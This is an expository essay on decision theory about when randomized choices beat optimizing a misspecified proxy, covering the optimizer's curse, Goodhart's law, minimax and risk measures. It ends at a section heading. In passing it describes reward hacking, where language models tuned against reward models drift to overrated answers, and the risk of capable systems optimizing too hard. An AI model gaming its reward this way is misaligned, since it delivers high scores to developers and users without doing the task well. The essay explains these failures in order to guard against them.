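# When randomized policies outperform optimizers under a misspecified objective

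## What does it mean for a random choice to beat an optimal one?

Decision theory's standard advice for choosing among options with uncertain results is to score each option and take the one with the highest score. This advice is hard to fault when the score measures what the chooser cares about, but often the score measures something else. Schools select pupils by test results, firms pick managers by sales figures, and engineers tune language models against a score that only predicts human approval. The top option under such a score may be the one whose score is most wrong, and in some of these cases a random draw would have done better.

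It seems impossible for a random choice to beat an optimal one, because the expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' values, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. If three options are worth 9, 6 and 4, no set of probabilities gives an expected value above 9. Icard (2019) gives an everyday example in *Why Be Random?* A driver at a stop sign at an empty junction weighs the time saved by driving through against the small chance of a fine. Tossing a coin seems pointless, because one of the two actions must look at least as good as the other, and the driver can just take it.

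A random choice can beat an optimal one when "optimal" means scoring highest, but the two choices are compared by what the chooser actually wanted. The highest-scoring option always scores at least as well as the average option. If the score differs from what the chooser wanted, though, that option may have any true value, including the lowest of all the options.

### The basic terms

A traveller in an unfamiliar town wants a good dinner and chooses a restaurant by its online rating. The true objective is the quality of the dinner, which the traveller wants to be high but cannot observe in advance. The rating is a proxy, a score that stands in for the true objective. A proxy is misspecified if it differs from the true objective on some options, as when one restaurant has bought its reviews. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models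 that get high scores without doing their tasks well, reserves "misspecified" for proxies that put options in the wrong order. This narrower definition makes sense, because ratings that were one star too high for every restaurant would still rank the restaurants correctly.

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For a traveller choosing a restaurant, "go to the top-rated place that is open" is a deterministic policy, because the same situation always leads to the same action. A randomized policy sets the probability of each action and then picks one by chance. A traveller who writes the names of four well-rated restaurants on slips of paper and draws one is following a randomized policy that gives each restaurant a probability of one quarter. Such a policy need not be haphazard, since the traveller still decides which restaurants to include.

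Suppose three of the four restaurants serve dinners worth 8 out of 10, and the one with the bought reviews serves a dinner worth 2. The expected value of the draw, its probability-weighted average, is (8 + 8 + 8 + 2) / 4 = 6.5.

Now suppose the traveller knows that exactly one of the four restaurants is a fraud, but not which one. A rule's guarantee is the lowest expected true value it can have under any error the assumptions allow. Any fixed choice has a guarantee of 2, because that restaurant might be the fraud. The draw has a guarantee of 6.5, because its expected value is the same whichever restaurant is the fraud. Regret is the gap between the value obtained and the value the traveller would have obtained knowing the truth. A fixed choice can lead to a regret of 6, while the draw has an expected regret of 1.5.

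### A rare bad option at the top

Chatbot developers commonly train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will approve of, then tune the chatbot to score well on it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the example of a chatbot with three possible answers to one prompt. The true value of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that happened to be favored in the preference data but has no bearing on acceptability.

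| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before tuning | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True value | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The policy that maximizes the proxy always gives answer C, which has a true value of 0.4. The untuned chatbot samples from its usual answers, so its expected true value is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. This is well above the maximizer's 0.4 but below the best answer's 0.9, which no average over these answers can exceed.

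A developer who tested this proxy on the chatbot's ordinary output would find few problems. Its correlation with true value over those answers is about 0.88, because C appears only once in fifty answers. But C is the only answer whose proxy score exceeds its true value, and it scores 0.02 higher than any other answer, so a maximizer gives it every time.

Randomness does not cause this result, though. C is the worst answer available, so any other answer beats it. Always giving B yields 0.6, and always giving A yields 0.9. The untuned chatbot does well because it stays close to ordinary behaviour, where C is rare.

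### Better than what?

The claim that a random rule performs better means little without a stated comparison. Three comparisons are common, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

The weakest benchmark is the option that scores highest on the proxy. A random rule beats it whenever that option is bad enough, and many fixed choices may beat it too, as the chatbot example shows.

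It is much harder to beat every deterministic rule. The traveller's slips of paper do so because they make the choice random, but this helps only because the traveller judges rules by their worst case. Someone who puts equal odds on each restaurant being the fraud would expect 6.5 from any of them, and with any single set of probabilities, randomizing brings no gain over the best deterministic choice. In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann compare randomized and deterministic rules for decision-makers who guard against the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", the set of distributions they cannot rule out.

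The random rule can also be compared with the best rule given all the available information. Nothing beats that rule by definition, so the important questions are how far short the random rule falls and whether a little more information would close the gap. A traveller who asks a knowledgeable local gets a dinner worth 8.

Research on promotions provides figures for all three. Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, simulated an organization of 160 positions on six levels that fills each vacancy from the level below. They tested two assumptions about competence after a promotion. In one, competence carries over to the new job with small variations. In the other, which they call the Peter hypothesis after the psychologist Laurence Peter, competence in the new job is unrelated to competence in the old one. For each of four promotion rules, the table gives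 the change in the organization's efficiency, in percent, along with the rule's guarantee and its largest regret against the best of the four.

| Whom to promote | Competence carries over | Competence unrelated | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best | +9 | −10 | −10 | 22 |
| The worst | −5 | +12 | −5 | 14 |
| Anyone, at random | +2 | +1 | +1 | 11 |
| The best (47%) or the worst (53%), at random | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 10.5 |

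Promoting the best means maximizing a proxy, performance in the current job. Under the Peter hypothesis, random promotion beats promoting the best by 11 points. Random promotion also has a better guarantee than always promoting the best or always promoting the worst. This doesn't show that it beats every deterministic rule, since Pluchino and colleagues compared only a handful, and a firm that alternated between promoting the best and the worst on a fixed schedule might do about as well. A firm that found out which hypothesis held would gain 9 or 12 points, compared with 1 or 2 from random promotion.

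The case for random promotion also depends heavily on the assumption that performance in the old job does not predict performance in the new one. In a later paper also titled *The Peter Principle Revisited*, Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (2025) simulated 100,000 workers with four skills each, in a hierarchy where neighbouring levels always share some required skills. When requirements changed gradually from level to level, promotion on merit kept a clear lead. Random promotion typically levelled off lower, at an efficiency of about 0.5, whether requirements changed gradually or sharply.

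Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers. The firms favoured strong sellers for promotion, yet the more a manager had sold before promotion, the less that manager tended to add to subordinates' sales. They estimated that promoting the people with the highest predicted managerial quality would have raised average managerial quality by 30%. The firms already recorded one useful predictor, the number of colleagues with whom a worker had shared sales credit. A firm with such records does not need a lottery, because it can repair its proxy. It may still choose not to repair it, because the prospect of promotion motivates people to sell and managerial quality may be only part of the firm's true objective.

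### How proxies go wrong

Whether a random rule helps depends a good deal on where the proxy's errors lie. Failures from optimizing a flawed proxy are usually grouped under Goodhart's law, popularly known as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits these failures into four mechanisms.

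In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests. If true value and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, we should expect half of a top scorer's lead over the average to be luck. The top scorer is still the best bet, so this error is a reason to discount the score but not to choose at random.

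The extremal kind of failure happens outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. According to Wang and colleagues, reward models have the same problem, because strong optimization pushes a language model toward outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where surface features come to dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* treats this error as harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. A rule that stays near familiar options has an advantage here because it is less likely to choose an option like Gans's answer C, which is rare and overrated.

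In the adversarial kind, someone else creates the error. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may be a legend, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The restaurant with the bought reviews is another example. Being unpredictable is itself useful against an opponent. If a penalty taker always shoots to the left, goalkeepers soon learn to dive that way, but they can't predict a side picked at random.

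The remaining mechanism, the causal kind, arises when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. This mechanism matters less for comparing random and fixed choices, because that comparison mostly takes the options and their values as given.

The size of the errors matters as well as their source. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. Long tails make the strong form more likely.

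### Mild optimization

A chooser does not have to pick between obeying the proxy completely and ignoring it. In Gans's example, tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The number λ sets how hard the tuning pursues the proxy, and smaller means harder. The three answers then give these expected true values:

| Strength of tuning | Expected true value |
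|---|---|
| None | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.857 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.005 | 0.555 |
| Full maximization | 0.4 |

Pursuing the proxy a little helps, mainly by moving probability from B to A. Past a certain point, pursuing it further moves probability to C, and the gains reverse.

This kind of deliberate restraint is called mild optimization. The term comes from Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. One of the agenda's eight problems was how to design systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard". Taylor and colleagues argued that a modest target is not enough, because a capable system told to make only 1,000 paperclips might still use every resource it could get to make sure that it had made 1,000 and that its sensors were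 working.

Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems of the time were mild optimizers because they were weak, and they expected that safeguard to fade as systems improved. They pointed to existing practices that resembled mild optimization, such as stopping a training run early to avoid overfitting, or limiting how far ahead a computer chess opponent searches so that people can enjoy the game. They also discussed accepting any plan that is good enough, and drawing at random from the top-ranked fraction of a trusted set of actions, a rule Taylor had named a quantilizer. They saw no ready way to penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because nobody had a clear way to measure how hard it was optimizing.

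## When does randomizing bring no gain?

A random draw has nothing to offer a chooser who can put one set of probabilities on what the true objective might be. Such a set of probabilities, fixed before the choice, is a prior. Write p(θ) for the prior probability of objective θ, and V(a, θ) for the true value of action a if θ is the true objective. The expected true value of the action is then v(a) = Σ p(θ) V(a, θ), summed over the objectives. A randomized rule that takes action a with probability δ(a) has the expected value

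Σ δ(a) v(a) ≤ max v(a),

because the probabilities δ(a) are never negative and sum to 1. That is the whole proof. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so shifting probability from a worse action to a better one always helps, and the shifting ends with everything on the best action. Icard notes that a similar argument covers infinitely many actions and states. Any case for randomizing must therefore rest on a way of valuing rules that lets a mixture be worth more than each of its ingredients, as judging by the worst case can, and some measures of risk.

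In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) considers a traveller choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a long trip with a safe one. The first flight runs late 20% of the time, in which case the traveller misses the tight connection. The short trip is worth 1 if the traveller makes the connection and 0 if not, so its expected value is 0.8. If the long trip is worth 0.7 on days when the short one would have worked and 0.9 on other days, its expected value is 0.74. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives 0.77, which is less than the short trip's 0.8. The coin can match the better trip only if both trips have the same expected value, and in that case a coin with any bias does equally well.

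The best deterministic choice in this argument is the action with the highest expected true value, which may not be the one with the highest proxy score. For example, a video service might have three designs for its recommendation system, which it scores by hours watched. It believes there is a 70% chance that hours measure what viewers value and a 30% chance that some of those hours are compulsive viewing that people regret.

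| Design | Value if hours are a good measure (the proxy score) | Value if they are not | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7.4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Maximizing the proxy means choosing A. Drawing one of the three designs at random has an expected value of about 4.5, far better than A, but B is worth 7.4. The service needs the last column to know that the draw beats A, and with that column it could choose B directly.

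### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even when estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect its value to fall short of that estimate. This is because the highest estimate is often high partly because it overestimates the option's value.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let s be an option's score and t its true value. Let w be the top scorer and b the option that is truly best. Then

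s(w) − t(w) ≥ s(w) − t(b) ≥ s(b) − t(b).

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the second because w scores at least as high as b. Because the scores are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages at least zero.

Smith and Winkler considered options with identical true values and independent, bell-shaped errors. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the true values differ, because the option with the highest score is then more likely to be the best one rather than a lucky one. It also shrinks when the scores share an error. For example, if a company compares several ways of developing one oil field, a wrong guess about the amount of oil shifts all the scores together.

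Choosing at random would eliminate the expected disappointment without improving the choice. Suppose three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in their original paper, put the expected disappointment here at 0.54 rather than 0.22. The highest-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time, so its average true value is at least 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, even if every wrong choice is the worst option. A random pick causes no disappointment on average, because it isn't selected for its high score, but its average true value is 0.

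Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates. The chooser starts with a prior for the true values, combines it with the scores by Bayes' rule, and picks the option with the highest resulting average, called the posterior mean. This removes the curse, because a posterior mean is already the expected true value given all the scores, including the fact that this option scored highest. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

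estimate = m + k(s − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. A noisier score makes k smaller and moves the estimate closer to m.

Suppose a firm has three job applicants from a population with an average ability of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If all three took the same test, with noise σ = 10, then k is one half for everyone. If their scores come from different sources, the noise may differ. Perhaps A had a single short interview (σ = 20), B has years of work records (σ = 5), and C took the test (σ = 10).

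| Applicant | Score | Estimate with equal noise | Estimate with unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| B | 64 | 57 | 61.2 |
| C | 56 | 53 | 53 |

If the scores are equally noisy, shrinking them lowers the firm's expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so the firm still hires A. When the noise is unequal, shrinking ranks B above A. Choosing between them by coin toss would then give an expected ability of 57.6, which is better than hiring A, the top scorer, but worse than hiring B.

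When errors are not normally distributed, equal noise does not always preserve the ranking. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, an extremely high score is better evidence of an error than of merit, and past some point the shrunken estimate of an option's true value falls as its score rises. Choosing the option with the best estimate is still better than randomizing.

Ben-Haim points out that the harder problem is where to get the probabilities. Someone choosing among many similar options can estimate them from the options themselves. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model for online experiments that estimates how much true effects vary across experiments and shrinks each result by a factor specific to that result. This approach helps little with a single unfamiliar decision, or with a proxy whose worst errors occur where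 nobody has collected data.

### Actions that can be averaged

In some problems a deterministic rule suffices without any prior. Suppose a doctor must choose a dose of a drug, the ideal dose θ is unknown, and the harm equals the squared distance between the dose given and θ. The doctor could toss a coin between 10 and 20 milligrams, or simply give 15. The expected harm of the coin toss is

½(10 − θ)² + ½(20 − θ)² = (15 − θ)² + 25.

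The coin toss does 25 units more harm than the middle dose for every value of θ, so it is worse on average under every prior and also in the worst case.

By Jensen's inequality, randomizing brings no gain when the average of any two available actions is also available and the loss is convex, meaning that the loss from the average action never exceeds the average of the losses. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove that under these conditions, in every state of the world, the mean action does at least as well as a random choice among finitely many deterministic rules.

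Both conditions can fail. Some options, such as four restaurants, can't be averaged. In other cases the average is worse than either option. A driver heading for a tree can avoid it by steering left or right, but would hit it by averaging the two and going straight.

### Observations that can replace a coin

A chooser who sees something before acting can use it as a source of randomness. The traveller who drew slips of paper to guard against one fraudulent restaurant in four could instead assign each restaurant a quarter of a watch dial and go to the one where the second hand is pointing. This rule is deterministic, since the same position of the hand always leads to the same restaurant. It gives the same guarantee as the slips because the hand's position is unrelated to which restaurant is fraudulent.

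Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved a general result of this kind in 1951. Suppose finitely many probability distributions could have produced the observation, and each gives every single observation probability zero, as with an exact measurement of weight or time. Then for every randomized rule there is a deterministic rule with the same expected value under each distribution. The deterministic rule divides the possible observations among the actions so finely that it chooses each action as often, and in the same circumstances, as the randomized rule does. *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) extended the result to very general sets of actions and losses.

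When there are infinitely many possible distributions, the observation needs extra variation for randomizing to bring no gain. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017), in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*, study a chooser facing a hostile nature that picks the distribution. In one of their examples, the observation is a pair of numbers and nature influences only the first, so the chooser can use the second in place of a coin flip.

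Under the theorem, a coin is unnecessary, but the choice must still depend on something as patternless as a coin flip. The theorem does not cover coarse observations, such as ratings in whole stars, because they may not divide finely enough. If the traveller's choice depends on a watch, a fraudster who can see the watch can also predict the choice.

### Complete class theorems

Complete class theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, concern admissible rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Some people take these theorems as proof that every sensible rule is a Bayes rule, meaning one that does best on average under some prior.

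With finitely many possible states and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives each state a positive probability is admissible. Duanmu and Roy explain that this correspondence can fail with infinitely many states. For example, the sample average is an admissible estimate of the centre of a bell curve that could lie anywhere on a line, but it is not a Bayes rule for any proper prior. Under suitable conditions, admissible rules are still limits of Bayes rules. However, Charles Stein showed that such a limit can be inadmissible when we estimate several averages at once.

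These theorems do not rule out randomizing. Drawing one of the four restaurants at random is an admissible rule, and it is a Bayes rule for the prior that gives each restaurant an equal chance of being the fraud. Under that prior every fixed choice does equally well, so the theorems do not rank the draw above or below the fixed choices. Wald did show that deterministic Bayes rules are enough under certain conditions, but one of those conditions is that every prior has a unique best rule, which excludes such ties.

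The theorems also don't supply the right prior. Always taking the proxy's top option is a Bayes rule for someone who trusts the proxy completely. Admissibility is also a weak requirement. Predicting 15 degrees every day is admissible if the evidence never rules out 15 degrees, because the prediction is perfect on days when it is 15 degrees and no other forecasting rule can do at least as well in every state.

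### Can more thought always replace a random draw?

Yudkowsky (2008) made a broader case against randomness in *Worse Than Random*. He argued that if adding randomness improves a method, some step of the method must have been doing worse than random, and that anyone who knows this can use that knowledge to build a "superior derandomized algorithm".

One of his examples is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. Entering 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it. Entering random combinations is much better, and takes 160,000 attempts on average. It is better because a combination that has failed once will fail again, but for the same reason it is better still to try each combination once, in order. That takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000.

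In another example, a learning program sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and predicts blue with 90% probability. Its programmer mixes some random cards into the data, which brings the prediction down to 70%. The program was overreacting to each card, and the random cards offset part of this, but they also made patterns in the order of the cards harder to detect. Making the program react less to each card would have corrected the prediction without obscuring those patterns.

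The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, held a similar view that a nonrandomized method can always do better with the same data if one thinks harder. The argument fits many cases of a bad proxy. In Gans's chatbot example, a developer who knew which answer was overrated could exclude it. The argument is weaker when the chooser knows that some top-scoring option is overrated but cannot tell which. More thinking may not help then, although under a single prior a random draw still cannot beat the best fixed choice.

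Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. Randomness can defeat an intelligent adversary, and using all of one's knowledge may take more computation than it is worth. Much of the later disagreement is about how common these exceptions are.

### Opponents who predict the chooser

The linearity proof assumes that an action's value does not depend on how the chooser came to pick it. This assumption fails when an opponent can learn the chooser's rule before playing. In rock-paper-scissors, such an opponent beats any fixed choice every time, but can only break even on average against a rule that plays each move with equal probability. The value v(a) then changes with the probabilities δ, so the sum Σ δ(a) v(a) is no longer an average of fixed numbers.

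Randomizing can help even when the opponent is not a genius. *The Power of Noise*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky, accepts the argument from a single prior as "iron-clad" but points out that anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing by playing at random. A Bayesian could answer that the loser should estimate what the opponent will do and play the best response, which is paper if rock is even slightly likelier than the other two moves. Icard grants this but observes that a skilled opponent may have anticipated the reasoning that led to paper. Noticing your own inclination toward paper is then evidence that the opponent will play scissors.

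Randomizing can also reduce the incentive to manipulate a proxy. If every traveller goes to the top-rated restaurant, a restaurant gains a lot by buying the top rating. If travellers instead pick at random from the ten best-rated places, a bought top rating brings in about a tenth as many of them, so fewer restaurants may cheat.

### Choosers with limited memory

Icard's most original argument does not depend on an opponent. He returns to the driver at the stop sign, who had no reason to toss a coin at a single junction. The driver now faces 35 stop signs. Each time the driver fails to stop, there is a 10% chance of a fine of 20. Stopping wears out the car at a compounding rate, so K stops cost a total of 1.1 to the power K. The expected total costs are as follows.

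| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Always skip | 70 |

The best plan is deterministic, but the driver must keep count to follow it. A driver who cannot remember earlier signs has only two deterministic rules, always stopping and always skipping, and choosing at random at each sign beats both. Tossing one coin at the start of the trip to choose between the two rules would not help, because the expected loss would be an average of theirs, 28.1 and 70. Repeated draws help because they let the driver skip about one sign in ten within a trip, which no mixture of the two fixed rules can do.

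Memory limits also affect learning. Icard describes an observer who must work out whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely initially. The observer can remember only a current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once. A better, randomized rule, from work by Hellman and Cover around 1970, returns to the 99% guess with about 3% probability after each heads. It is right about 77% of the time, however long the tosses continue.

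Animals seem to behave similarly. In experiments that Icard cites, pigeons earned food for pecking two keys in sequences that used all short patterns equally often. When the reward depended on two-peck patterns, the birds learned simple deterministic solutions. When it depended on three-peck patterns, the shortest perfect solution was a cycle of eight pecks, and almost all the birds ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

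In these results, even a designer with unlimited time to think would give a forgetful agent a random rule, so more thought cannot always replace a random draw. But the results don't show that randomizing protects against a bad proxy, because the objective is known in both cases. The driver knows what fines and wear cost, and the observer knows what counts as a correct guess.

Icard's other reason to randomize is a limit on thinking, which is closer to the problem of proxies. A chooser sometimes has to act before working out a sensible prior, and the best option found so far may be a random one. A penalty taker, for example, has no time to work out what the goalkeeper is likely to do. *The Power of Noise* gives an example in which even plenty of time would not help. Quicksort, a common sorting method, repeatedly picks an element and splits the rest into those that belong before it and those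 that belong after. With any simple fixed way of picking, some lists take very long to sort. Picking at random makes the expected time short for every list. A programmer who writes a sorting routine for strangers cannot know which lists they will sort, and so has good reason to judge the routine by its worst list rather than by an average over an invented prior.

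## When does randomizing improve the worst case?

A random mixture of options can have a better worst case than any single option in it. Abraham Wald turned this observation into a general theory by treating a decision as a game. The chooser picks a rule, and an imaginary opponent called nature then picks the state of the world where that rule does worst. Nature knows the chooser's probabilities but not the result of the draw.

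### Wald's game

A ship's captain must choose among three routes without knowing whether a storm lies to the north or the south. The table gives the delay in hours.

| Route | Storm in the north | Storm in the south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Southern | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Canal | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The canal has the smallest worst-case delay of any single route. But if the captain takes the northern route with probability 3/8 and the southern route with probability 5/8, the expected delay is 5 hours wherever the storm is, which is less than the canal's worst-case delay.

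To see why, we can plot each route as a point, with its delay from a northern storm on one axis and its delay from a southern storm on the other. A draw between two routes lies on the straight line between their points, and draws among all three fill the triangle, which is the convex hull of the points. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) use the same picture in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, with payoffs in place of losses. The minimax rule is the point in the triangle whose larger coordinate is smallest. We can find it by growing a square outward from the origin until it touches the triangle. They first touch at (5, 5), on the side between the northern and southern routes, so the minimax rule is a draw between those two routes.

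If the canal's delay were only 4 hours, the square would touch the canal's point first, and the captain should just take the canal. Randomizing also doesn't help if the same state is worst for every option, because the chooser can pick the option that does best in that state. Randomizing helps when different options fail in different states and no single option does well enough in all of them.

Now suppose that nature moves first. It sets a probability q that the storm is in the north, and the captain learns q before choosing. The expected delays are 10q for the northern route, 8 − 6q for the southern route and 6 for the canal. Nature does the most harm with q = 1/2, where the captain's best choice costs 5 hours, the same as before. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees this agreement whenever there are finitely many options and states. With L(a, θ) for the loss from action a in state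 θ,

min over δ of max over θ of Σ δ(a) L(a, θ) = max over p of min over a of Σ p(θ) L(a, θ).

The left side is the best guarantee from any draw δ, and the right side is the expected loss under the least favourable prior, the prior p that is worst for the chooser. Without draws, the captain's best guarantee would be 6 hours and the two sides would differ.

At even odds, the northern route also takes 5 hours on average, so choosing a route at random doesn't improve the average. But a random choice averages 5 hours whatever the odds, whereas the northern route takes 10 if the storm is there.

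A rule with the same expected loss in every state is an equalizer. The captain's draw and the canal are both equalizers, but the canal is not minimax. An equalizer is minimax if it is also a Bayes rule for some prior. Any other rule then has at least as large an expected loss under that prior, so in some state its expected loss is at least as large as the equalizer's. The canal is not a Bayes rule because no value of q makes it the best route.

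Some worst-case problems have a deterministic solution. In an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, a health agency must decide when to treat patients who are equally likely to have Covid or the flu. The treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 10% of flu cases. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together. However they are related, the expected value is 8.5 for treating everyone with a cough and 6.5 for treating everyone with a fever. They prove that with two states and two actions, relying on the best single source of information gives the best guarantee. If one source is strictly best, every other rule, including every random one, has a lower guarantee.

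### Urns and projects

Delage and colleagues illustrate the gain from randomizing with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the ball has that colour and winning $1 if it does not. If the player always names red, the worst-case expected payoff is −1, because every ball might be red. Always naming blue is no better. If the player names red with probability p, the worst-case expected payoff is −2|p − ½|, which is highest, at 0, when the player chooses by flipping a fair coin. The coin flip is an equalizer, meaning that its expected payoff is the same whatever the urn contains.

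The gain from randomizing grows with the number of colours. If the urn may hold balls of K colours, naming one at random loses with probability 1/K, so its expected value is 1 − 2/K. With 100 colours this is 0.98, while the worst case for any fixed colour is still −1. The traveller's choice of restaurant is much the same problem with four colours.

In their business example, a manager must choose one of five projects. Each project will turn out to have either a low or a high value, measured in millions of dollars.

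| Project | Low value | High value | Expected value at even odds | Worst-case expected value | Probability in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | −0.05 | 47% |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | −0.10 | 30% |
| 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | −0.51 | 23% |

The manager thinks each project has about an even chance of a low value but does not fully trust this estimate. The chance may be higher than one half, and for projects 3, 4 and 5 it may be as high as 1. However, the errors share a budget, so if one project's chance of a low value is at its maximum, the chance for each of the others is one half.

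The worst-case expected value is then 0.50 million for the best single project and 1.48 million for the best mixture. (Delage and colleagues name project 5 as the best single project, but their own formula gives project 1.) The mixture contains only the three projects with the worst individual guarantees. At even odds it is worth 2.31 million. It loses 0.82 to 0.83 million if any one of its three projects is certain to have its low value, so the loss is nearly the same whichever project is affected.

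In exchange for this protection, the manager accepts a lower expected value if the odds really are even, 2.31 million from the mixture instead of 3.06 million from project 5.

### How general is the gain?

Delage and colleagues prove that the urn example is not special to people who care only about expected value. Their theorem covers risk measures, which are formulas that score an uncertain payoff, with a higher score meaning more risk. It requires three things of the measure:

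- It is ambiguity-averse, which in their framework means that it scores a payoff by the worst distribution in the ambiguity set.
- It works in units of money, so that a better payoff never has a higher score and an extra dollar for certain lowers the score by exactly one.
- It is continuous, so that a tiny change in the distribution of payoffs cannot make the score jump.

For every such measure there is a decision problem in which some random rule strictly beats all deterministic ones.

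The proof uses the urn with K colours. For any fixed colour, some contents of the urn make the bet a certain loss, so its worst-case risk is that of a sure loss of $1. Choosing a colour uniformly at random loses with probability 1/K whatever is in the urn. Because the risk measure is continuous, the risk of this random choice approaches that of a sure gain of $1 as K grows, which is 2 lower than the risk of a sure loss. With enough colours, randomizing therefore has a lower worst-case risk than any fixed choice. The theorem does not apply to a measure that depends only on the worst possible outcome, because such a measure is not continuous and treats even a one-in-a-million chance of losing as a certain loss.

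The theorem shows only that randomizing helps in some problems. As with the doctor's dose, randomizing does not help if the chooser can average any two options and the risk measure is convex, even when the distribution is ambiguous.

When the distribution is known, most common measures never reward a draw.

| Measure | What it penalizes | Can a draw between two options beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Low average utility | No |
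| Value-at-risk | A large loss at a chosen probability level | No |
| Conditional value-at-risk | The average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases | No |
| Mean-variance | Squared distance from the mean, above or below | No |
| Mean semi-variance | Squared distance below the mean | Yes |
| Mean absolute deviation | Distance from the mean, without squaring | Yes |

If risk is measured by variance, randomizing between two options never helps, because the variance of the mixture is at least the average of the two variances, and any gap between their means increases it. Under conditional value-at-risk, randomizing can be worse than either option. For example, suppose one option is a sure loss of 1 and the other loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The average loss over the worst half of cases is 1 for each option, but 1.25 for a coin toss between them.

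Semi-variance behaves differently. Suppose the manager trusts the even odds and minimizes risk, measured as semi-variance minus expected value. Project 2 is the best single choice, with a risk of −0.53. A coin toss between project 1 (−0.52) and project 3 (−0.15) has a risk of −0.57, and the best randomization, which picks project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19%, has a risk of −0.69. The coin toss helps because it lowers the mean from project 3's 1.73 million to 1.23 million. Project 3's low value then falls 1.28 million short of the mean instead of 1.78 million, and squaring magnifies the difference. Since the coin toss lowers the benchmark without improving any payoff, this is as much a reason to doubt the measure as to randomize.

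A manager who uses conditional value-at-risk never benefits from randomizing when the probabilities are known, but may benefit when they are unknown.

### Choosing a treatment when the data cannot decide

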